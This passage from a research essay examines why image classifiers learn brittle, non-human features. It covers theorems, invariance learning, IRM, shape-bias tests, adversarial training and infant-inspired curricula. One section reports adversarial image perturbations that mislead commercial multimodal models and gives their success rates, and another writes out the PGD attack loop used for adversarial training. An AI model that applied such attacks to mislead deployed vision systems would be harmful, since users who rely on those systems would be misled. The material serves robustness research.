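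Suggala and colleagues prove a result for a case where the data do not favour a robust classifier over a fragile one. Only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates in their data ever vary, and the rest are always zero. They train the classifier by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. The weights on the constant coordinates do not affect any answer during training, so they stay at their random starting values. The trained classifier has the best possible accuracy, but an adversary can change its answer on at least 95% of inputs by altering the coordinates that were always zero. The more constant coordinates there are, the smaller the change needed. Unlimited data of the same kind would not help, because those coordinates would still never vary.

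By the definitions used so far, this classifier doesn't rely on brittle features, because a coordinate that is always zero cannot correlate with anything. Its flaw is a bug of the kind Nakkiran produced. Ties can therefore leave a classifier vulnerable even where step 1 is false.

With realistic pictures, it is normally impossible to tell whether the data favour a brittle classifier or merely permit one. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by making pictures whose optimal classifier they could calculate. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new pictures from the models. They built 15 datasets, 12 of faces and three of handwritten digits, in which the optimal classifier was both accurate and robust, so the data did not favour a brittle one.

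Convolutional networks learned brittle classifiers on all 15. For smiling faces, an attack on the optimal classifier had to move a picture by an average distance of 3.14, which visibly changes the face. An attack on the network needed only 0.86, and changes below about 1.5 are almost impossible to see in these pictures. Wider networks, deeper networks and up to a million training pictures made no significant difference.

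A different learner, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, did much better on the same pictures. It compares a new picture with stored training pictures and gives more influence to those closer to it in straight-line distance. An attack on this learner had to move a picture by 2.23 on average. The pattern was similar on real photographs, although on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes the support vector machine was on average 7% less accurate than the network.

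This experiment seems to me the best evidence for step 3 in the tied case, because the data were fixed and only the learner changed. It also complicates step 4, because the preference came from outside the data even though nobody wrote down a perturbation set or trained against an adversary. The support vector machine was robust because its design measures similarity by straight-line distance, the same measure Richardson and Weiss used for their attacks. They also had to choose a suitable rate for the influence to fade, since too slow a rate gave brittle classifiers.

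The available theorems count against the objection that ordinary network training would itself favour robust solutions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies networks with one hidden layer under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It proves that training is biased towards non-robust solutions in settings where robust ones exist, even when robustness is measured only on the training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, obtained a similar result for data in clusters whose centres have little correlation with one another. In their setting, the same bias makes the network do well on new data but leaves it open to attacks that change the input only slightly. Neither result covers deep networks, so they show only that training can favour non-robust solutions.

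For linear classifiers, adversarial training is also a prior in the narrow sense of a tie-breaker. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for these classifiers, gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges towards the robust max-margin direction. This is roughly the classifier that leaves the most room between the classes after the adversary has perturbed the inputs.

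Dividing the possibilities into "favoured" and "tied" leaves out a third. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that a robust classifier might exist, and the data might contain enough information to identify it, but finding it might take an impractical amount of computation.

### Underspecification

Ties of this kind are common well outside adversarial examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which of these models it returns may depend on an incidental choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters.

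They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model has to use something undesirable. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors' judgement may have used information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for that dataset must use the ink. That model is unreliable in a clinic where nobody has marked the skin yet. D'Amour and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as describing structural conflicts, though the example of a perfectly accurate and robust classifier belongs with the ties.

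Researchers can test this distinction by training the same model several times with different seeds, checking that ordinary accuracy stays the same, and then comparing the models on "stress tests", whose inputs are chosen to reveal how a model reaches its answers. If the models fail in different ways, the data did not determine the behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

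Brittle features give mixed results on this test. Nakkiran's standard attack often also worked on a freshly trained network, but the modified attack almost never did. This is consistent with the data favouring some brittle features while others are accidents of a single training run.

Consistent failure is harder to interpret than varied failure. Richardson and Weiss found that convolutional networks were brittle on all their datasets, although nothing in the data explained it. Networks with the same design share built-in preferences, so they can all learn the same features even when others would fit the data equally well. Retraining with new seeds can therefore show that the data allow more than one solution if the results differ, but matching results don't show that the data allow only one.

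In a structural conflict, a model that is better by human standards will score lower on the usual accuracy test. But D'Amour and colleagues suggest that when the problem is underspecification, imposing the right preference need not reduce accuracy.

### What the general theorems prove

The examples so far concern particular datasets and learners. Three older, more general results seem to support the same conclusion more directly, since each shows that data alone are not enough for some kind of learning.

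The earliest is the argument of Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner with no bias, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data, can't say anything about cases it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, have an example that makes this easy to check. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright and whether it smells. There are eight possible bowls and 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. After the person has tried six of the bowls, four labellings remain. For each untried bowl, two of the four make it tasty and two do not. (Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction in philosophy is a close relative.)

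Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, developed this kind of counting into what people now call a no-free-lunch theorem. Every learning method has the same error on cases outside the training set when that error is averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight. In the oatmeal example, this average is one half. Cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-out data, does no better on this average than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. The result holds for losses that only count mistakes, but Wolpert (1995) noted in a working paper that some differences between methods return under other losses, such as squared error.

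The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because under it the six bowls a person has tried carry no information about the other two. If photographs were like that, neither snouts nor invisible patterns would predict the labels of new photographs, but both do. The theorem therefore can't explain why accuracy fails to favour human-like features, since it would equally rule out the success that step 1 depends on.

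The claim that the data do not favour human-like features fits altered pictures better than ordinary ones. Average accuracy on the data distribution depends only on pictures that occur in it. If an altered picture has no chance of occurring, the label a model gives it does not affect that accuracy, so only the learner's bias can determine the label.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) take the case against the theorem's practical importance further in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that real datasets are unusually simple, in the sense that a short program could reproduce their labels, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns too. To show how general this bias is, they reshaped tables of data, on airline delays for instance, into images and trained vision networks on them. Although the tables had nothing in common with photographs, the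 networks learned well enough for Goldblum and colleagues to prove guarantees about their performance on new cases. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, favoured simple sequences.

If that is right, learners need a bias, but it can be generic rather than designed around human perception. This would undermine step 4 if human-like features also happened to be the simplest accurate ones. Richardson and Weiss's experiment makes this doubtful. Their networks were convolutional, one of the designs in which Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simplicity, and still learned brittle classifiers. Goldblum and colleagues' argument is about problems on which a learner generalises poorly, which they distinguish from adversarial inputs that defeat a model that generalises well.

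The most relevant general result is about learning "disentangled" representations without labels. In these representations, each number stands for one underlying factor of a picture, such as the size or brightness of an object. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that no method can reliably find one from the pictures alone unless there are biases in both the method and the data.

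A simple case shows why. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent bell-shaped quantities, brightness $b$ and size $s$, each with mean zero and variance one. Define two new quantities:

$$u = \frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The quantities $u$ and $v$ are also independent and bell-shaped, with the same mean and variance. Someone could rewrite the program to start from $u$ and $v$ and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot determine which pair the program used. People find brightness and size natural and would never think in terms of $u$ and $v$, but a learner cannot get that preference from the pictures.

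This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues claim about snouts and invisible patterns, but the theorem has narrower conditions. It assumes that the underlying factors are independent, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result without that assumption. It also covers arbitrary ways of generating data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the factors people have in mind. Finally, the theorem assumes that there are no labels, whereas a few pictures marked "bright" or "dim" would be enough to show that $b$ matters to someone.

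These results support a modest version of step 4, namely that every learner needs some preference that its data do not supply. They don't show that the preference has to be specifically human, or that anyone has to state it explicitly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no such preference has an absolute justification. We can show that a method works well relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, but no set is right for every situation. This also applies to a preference for human-like features, so its justification has to come from what people want the classifier for.

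### A weak reading and a strong reading

"The data do not favour human-like features" can mean two things. The weak reading is that labels and average accuracy do not favour features for being human-like. This is true almost by definition, since accuracy measures only whether a classifier's answers are correct. The data can still favour human-like features when they predict better, but only for that reason.

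None of the theorems above proves the strong reading, that no data of any kind could supply the preference, and the two-Gaussian model contains a counterexample. A standard learner would estimate exactly the covariance in Theorem 2 from wider clouds around the same centres, with standard deviations of about 1.05 and 0.245. Standard training on labelled points from those wider clouds, with no adversary, would therefore give the same classifier as robust training on the original points, and the preference would be in the data.

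It would be there because someone had decided that points so far from the original clouds should keep their labels. Step 3 requires only the weak reading. Step 4 is well supported if "outside the data" means outside the original dataset, but much more doubtful if it means that people could not express the preference by collecting different data.

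## Can more or richer data supply the missing preference?

People are the obvious reason to doubt the strong reading. They also learned to see from data, and tiny changes to a photograph do not make them mistake a panda for a gibbon. But their data are very different from a folder of photographs. Someone who walks round a cat sees the same cat from many angles, in changing light and partly hidden, while also hearing and touching it. People also get far more data. If vision took in 60 pictures a second, ten years of looking for 12 hours a day would supply about 9.5 billion pictures, compared with roughly 1.3 million in the standard ImageNet training set.

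The comparison with people does not settle much, because people also inherit a visual system that evolution shaped, which is itself a prior. It does suggest that richer data could remove brittle features if the data includes cases where those features fail, because training would then discourage the model from using them.

### What photographs teach already

Networks learn some invariances from ordinary datasets. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They measured how much transforming a picture changed each network's internal description of it, relative to the difference between the descriptions of two unrelated pictures. Training on ImageNet made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes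 in appearance such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. The convolutional design mattered less for shift invariance than its reputation suggests, since the transformer was more invariant to shifts even before training.

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that these invariances come mainly from the data, and that networks learn to ignore the kinds of variation the photographs contain. ImageNet shows objects in many positions and lighting conditions, but few of its images are tilted because photographers mostly hold the camera level. It also contains no adversarial examples, so training on it does not train a network to resist them.

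### Learning an invariance on purpose

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced a method called Augerino that learns how much invariance a task allows. It makes randomly transformed copies of each picture, for instance by rotating it through an angle between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and averages the network's predictions on them. It adjusts the range $\theta$ together with the network's weights $w$ to lower

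$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu_\theta}\big[\ell(f_w(gx))\big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $g$ is a random transformation from the current range, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, and $R(\theta)$ decreases as the range widens, so the second term favors wide ranges.

The method learned a range of rotation invariance that suited each task. On randomly rotated digits, it learned invariance to all rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. In another task, the label depended on which video-game character a picture showed and whether the character was upright or upside down. There it learned invariance to rotations of up to about 45 degrees, the most the labels allowed. When the label was the angle itself, it learned no invariance.

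The method that Benton and colleagues describe as learning from "training data alone" also relies on choices people made. The ordinary loss is flat across rotations that do not change the label, so the data give no reason to prefer a wide range of rotations to a narrow one. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) also points out that widening the range helps on new pictures but does not lower the training loss. The data do limit the range, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9, but the preference for the widest possible range comes from the second term in the loss, which people added. People also chose the allowed transformations (shifts, rotations, scalings and shears), which take six numbers to describe.

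No combination of those six could produce the pattern that turned the panda into a gibbon, which changes about 150,000 numbers separately. Adding random pixel noise would probably help as little as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits. Adding worst-case pixel changes would turn Augerino into adversarial training with a learned limit, and the loss would no longer be flat. Wherever brittle features add accuracy, raising the limit would raise the ordinary loss, so the method would settle on a small limit unless someone set $\lambda$ high. The choice of $\lambda$ would therefore determine the outcome, although it hardly mattered in the original experiments.

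### Training across several environments

A different approach relies on some correlations being less stable than others. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by their backgrounds, because most cows in its training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. Keeping the pictures separate by country, instead of pooling them, reveals that grass is an unstable sign of a cow, while the animal's shape is a stable one.

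Their method, usually called IRM, looks for an internal description of the picture for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice it minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ is the model's output. The second term is zero only if no environment would benefit from making the model's answers slightly more or less confident.

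*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested IRM on coloured digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were flipped, so shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single confidence level suits both and IRM's penalty cannot fall to zero. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in every environment, so it can avoid the penalty.

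| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is evidence against the strong reading, because the method learned to ignore colour from the difference between two sets of labelled pictures, without an explicit instruction to do so. However, people had kept the sets separate and decided that the method should rely on stable correlations.

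IRM can discourage a brittle feature only if the feature's reliability varies between environments. It might discourage the brittle features in medical images that failed under blur, if some of the training images were blurred. But if a faint pattern predicts "cat" equally well in every country and on every camera, IRM won't discourage it, even if an attacker could easily reverse it.

IRM can also require many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies across environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more than $d_e$ environments. Otherwise, it relies on the unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment. Two environments were enough for the digits, where only colour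 varied, but photographs might have thousands of unstable features.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier can nearly satisfy IRM's objective, and be nearly identical to the ideal classifier on the training data, yet still depend on unstable features. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a classifier from standard training. If the correlations there are reversed, its accuracy is almost zero. The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier. Still, an attack on brittle features reverses correlations in this way, so nearly satisfying IRM's objective during training would be little reassurance against such an attack.

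### Scale and shape bias

Perhaps no special method is necessary, and networks become more human-like as they and their datasets grow. The best-known evidence concerns shape bias, the tendency to recognise objects by outline instead of surface texture. The standard test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which trains networks on a curriculum modelled on infant vision, gives the usual formula:

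$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias is the number of pictures classified by shape, divided by the number classified by either shape or texture. People score about 96%. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, scored 87%, higher than any earlier model. Its training data also differed from that of smaller models, so its size may not fully explain the score.

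More recent work casts doubt on the test itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that matches the shape in 8% of its answers and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a few of the labels a model can give. When all labels were allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about which texture a picture showed. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised models' scores about as much as training them on stylised pictures did, so a large change in the score need not reflect any change in the model.

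Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate shape and texture pictures that people recognise reliably, and measured how highly a model ranks the correct label among all its labels. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49, almost exactly neutral, on the new ones. Two families of models trained on very large datasets, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape on the new test at every size examined. The better test therefore still supports the belief that large-scale training favours shape, but ResNet-50 may never have preferred texture as strongly as people thought.

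A preference for shape is also different from adversarial robustness. The changes in the shape test are large, visible and chosen without regard to the model, whereas an attack's changes are tiny and tailored to it. A network could recognise outlines by adding up many faint cues, and a small attack could still reverse its answer, as it can reverse the average in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Results from the new test support this distinction. Across 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, it found no significant change in the preference for shape, although the old test had found a large one. CLIP-style models prefer shape but are still easy to fool with adversarial attacks.

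### How much a network will accept as a cat

Accuracy on photographs, however many there are, covers a tiny part of what a classifier will accept. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the rest. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible pictures that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > p_0\}$$

$D$ is the number of values in a picture, and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's confidence in, say, "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1. When the confidence passes $p_0$, they start again from new noise.

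They estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions in which the samples differ:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This participation ratio is 10 if ten directions share all the variance equally, and $D$ if every direction has the same variance. A second method estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, but it gives only a lower bound for sets as large as these.

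| Network | Values per picture | Network's set | Natural photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The table gives participation ratios. CLIP matters most here because it learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of classes. It scores how well a picture matches a phrase, so the set consists of pictures whose score passes a threshold. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues replaced "a photo of a bedroom" with a string of random letters. The set for the random letters had practically the same dimension, and samples from both sets looked like noise. The dimension of the set therefore doesn't reflect how varied bedrooms are.

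CLIP's threshold was 0.6, but an ordinary photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. The set therefore excludes most real photographs of cats and contains pictures that CLIP matches to the phrase far more strongly than any of those photographs.

The study proposes that these enormous sets explain adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change can move any picture into it. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random picture falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. This model can't fully explain adversarial examples, because an attack limited to 8/255 per value can cover a squared distance of only about 3. In real networks, however, the measured distance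 fell towards zero as the set's dimension rose.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness from a public leaderboard. More robust networks had sets that were lower in dimension and further from random noise, though none of the networks was trained to lower the dimension. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them looked like those animals. In another with 43% robust accuracy, every ratio was above 1,300 and no sample was recognisable.

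The correlation is striking, but part of it may come from the threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often above 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks and would give them smaller sets even if nothing else differed. Starting from random noise can also affect the measured dimension. The noise already varies in every direction, so if a small adjustment is enough to reach the set, the samples will keep nearly all that variation. The dimension is then weak evidence about the set's shape, although an image the network labels "cat" would still lie close to any patch of noise.

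A more basic objection is that photographs understate what people accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and through static. Strictly, the set of images people accept as cats has all 3,072 dimensions, because slightly changing any value in a cat photograph still leaves a picture of a cat. This seriously weakens the comparison based on neighbouring samples, which would count those extra directions.

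The participation ratio is less affected because it gives little weight to directions with small variance. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a variance of roughly 0.06. If photographs had a ratio of 10, adding clearly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise it only to about 14. Adding drawings and negatives would raise it further, but probably not into the thousands. For a fair comparison, people would need to adjust noise step by step until they saw a cat, and researchers would need to measure how varied the resulting images were. The gap between people and networks looks real, but its size is uncertain until someone runs a similar test.

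Salvatore and colleagues argue that robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept as a class instead of ignoring particular features, and they present this as an alternative to Ilyas and colleagues' account. The two accounts seem compatible, since a network that responds to faint patterns will accept any noise that contains them. Under either account, training on far more pictures did not bring CLIP's boundary for what counts as a cat close to the human one.

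### Large multimodal models

The models people use now combine a vision system with a language model and learn from much more data than CLIP did, but they remain easy to mislead. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene, without using the target models to design the changes. When each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. At the more usual limit of 8/255, it succeeded 47.7% of the time on the six models tested at that limit. Those models have since been superseded, but they are far larger than any in the original debate.

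Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help, presumably because the reasoning starts from what the vision system has misread. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose only from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high effort.

Newer models show some signs of improvement. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack succeeded about 69% of the time on the two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% on the two small GPT-5 models. The lower rates might reflect better data, a different design or a deliberate defence. The attack was not tailored to either generation, so they might also mean only that the newer models resemble the attacker's stand-in model less.

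*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that the performance of ordinary multimodal models falls to near zero when attackers can use the model itself to compute changes to a picture. Replacing the vision system with one adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of pictures and captions helped most. It raised accuracy under attack on questions about pictures by 11.7% compared with earlier robust vision systems. Adversarially training an ordinary multimodal model made it worse on both clean and altered pictures.

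Scale clearly mattered in these experiments, and Malik and colleagues say that large-scale adversarial pretraining reduces the usual loss in general performance. But the extra data worked together with a set of perturbations that people had chosen.

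## How can people build the preference into a model?

The most direct way is to specify the changes a model should ignore and train it on the worst of them, as adversarial training does. Other methods build an invariance into the network, change the order of its training images, use measurements of human or animal perception, or constrain how the network's output responds to each pixel.

### Adversarial training

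People supply two things here, a way of measuring the size of a change and a limit on it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common choice for CIFAR-10, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8/255. Their program attacks each training picture like this:

1. Add a random change within the limit.
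2. Work out, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it would raise the network's loss.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from where it started.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the picture has taken ten steps.

In symbols, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_\theta(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

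where $\alpha = 2/255$, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling back. Eight steps can carry a value from one end of its range to the other, so the random start does not fix where it ends up. The program then adjusts the network's parameters. The loss has one term for wrong answers on the ordinary picture and another, with a weight of five, for any difference between the network's outputs on the ordinary and the attacked picture. That weight is a further human choice, since it sets how much ordinary accuracy to trade for robustness.

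The method works only if the loop finds nearly the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different places but with very similar losses. A much worse change could still exist, though a search that follows the gradient would probably not find it. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

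The distance measure matters as much as the limit. The main alternative caps the straight-line length of the whole change, usually at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This cap rules out moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a length of about 1.74, but it allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, which the per-value limit forbids. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained the same small network against each kind of attack. Under the per-value attack, the network trained on that attack kept 37.59% accuracy and the other kept 19.63%. Under the straight-line attack, the network trained on that attack kept 60.82% and the other kept 56.57%.

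### How much robustness, and at what cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a network's score if a tailored attack fools it more often. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network was still Bartoldson and colleagues', with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The original network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% and 87.14% on the same measures. The second-placed network would have ranked first with its 75.28% under the standard attacks, but an attack designed for it lowered its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

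Much of the progress came from more data. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures from image generators, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures. Another method on the leaderboard reached 57.09% robust accuracy without extra pictures and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic ones, using networks of similar size. More pictures therefore help a lot once people have specified the perturbation set, but they do little for adversarial robustness if no set is specified.

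This approach requires more and more computation. With the attack loop, each training step uses about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from the trend across many networks that matching people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. They predict that accuracy on attacked pictures will level off near 90%. People scored about the same in a small study, partly because some attacks change what a picture shows.

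The cost in ordinary accuracy is easy to underestimate, because papers on robust networks seldom say how well the same network does without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made that comparison for nearly all of the 186 robust networks on the leaderboard:

| Dataset and limit | Average change in ordinary accuracy | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
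| CIFAR-10, straight-line 0.5 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

For about half the networks, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a closely related design. The last column excludes those networks. Only two robust networks beat their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

These averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The leading network's 93.68% is only about a point below the leaderboard's standard network, but the standard network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic pictures. The best standard classifiers reach 99.5%, so with equal resources the loss is probably well over one point. The two-Gaussian model would lead us to expect a loss, because in that model a stronger adversary pulls the learner further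 from the most accurate rule.

Adversarial fine-tuning can make networks more robust to some changes that nobody specified. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that it helped with structural variations in pictures, but not with changes in the distribution of colours.

### Symmetry and augmentation

Someone who knows that orientation does not matter can build that in exactly. If $R$ turns a picture by 90 degrees and $f$ is any network's output, then the average

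$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(f(x)+f(Rx)+f(R^2x)+f(R^3x)\big)$$

is the same for all four orientations, because turning the picture only reorders the sum. Data augmentation is a looser way of doing the same thing. It trains the network on turned, cropped or blurred copies of each picture under the original label, which encourages the invariance without guaranteeing it.

Neither gives much protection from attacks, because an attacker's change is not a rotation. If adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the answer of $\bar f$, then adding $R\delta$ to the rotated picture $Rx$ changes it too, since $\bar f(Rx+R\delta)=\bar f(x+\delta)$. Because the symmetry is exact, every successful attack works in all four orientations when it is rotated with the picture.

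The same holds in practice for looser invariances. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained their baseline network with random flips, rotations, blur, perspective shifts and changes of brightness, sharpness and colour. Its shape bias was still only 0.34, and an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.001 cut its accuracy to 11%. They left out very small crops because these often remove the object's overall shape, and a network that has to label such fragments may learn to rely on texture.

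Better network design and data augmentation can still improve adversarial training a little. On RobustBench, a modified network design reached 71.07% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the ordinary design, both with 50 million synthetic pictures. A better augmentation recipe came with a similarly small gain, from 65.87% to 66.56%.

### Training in the order infants see

Newborns see a blurry, low-contrast world with little colour. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how vision changes from birth to age 25 and used them to filter a network's training pictures. Early in training, the pictures resemble a newborn's view, and the filtering fades as training goes on. The labels stay the same, and all testing uses ordinary sharp pictures.

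The filter has three parts. The first is blur, which they set from measured visual acuity. For a picture 100 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and 20/20 vision to about 0.13 pixels. The second part handles colour by mixing the picture with a grey copy:

$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

Here $S_t$ is sensitivity to colour at age $t$ in months, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

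The third part, contrast, turned out to matter most. The program splits a picture into waves of different widths, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how high the threshold is at birth, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls. In the balanced version $\beta$ is 0.0001, so at zero sensitivity a wave remains only if it has at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. At full sensitivity the threshold is zero, so every wave remains.

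On a set of 1.5 million photographs, the baseline had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The version that Lu and colleagues tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.03%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. A third version, tuned for shape, reached 0.90, presumably with a larger loss of accuracy, because shape bias and accuracy traded off across the settings they tried.

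Kim and colleagues showed that the usual measure of shape bias is unreliable, but the shape-tuned version also did better than the baseline on a second test. In this test, simple outlines, such as a cat or a guitar, are hidden in the layout of a natural scene. The shape-tuned version named the hidden shape in 36.21% of pictures, compared with 8.71% for the baseline and 15.17% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that is now out of date. A network trained on pictures with swapped textures, a common way of raising shape bias, named it in 14.32%.

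Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when only one aspect of vision is introduced in stages. Staging contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while staging acuity alone, through blur, gave 0.41. Most earlier work had focused on blur. They suggest that strong, broad waves in an image carry an object's overall structure while weak ones mostly carry texture, so a contrast threshold removes texture more selectively than blur does.

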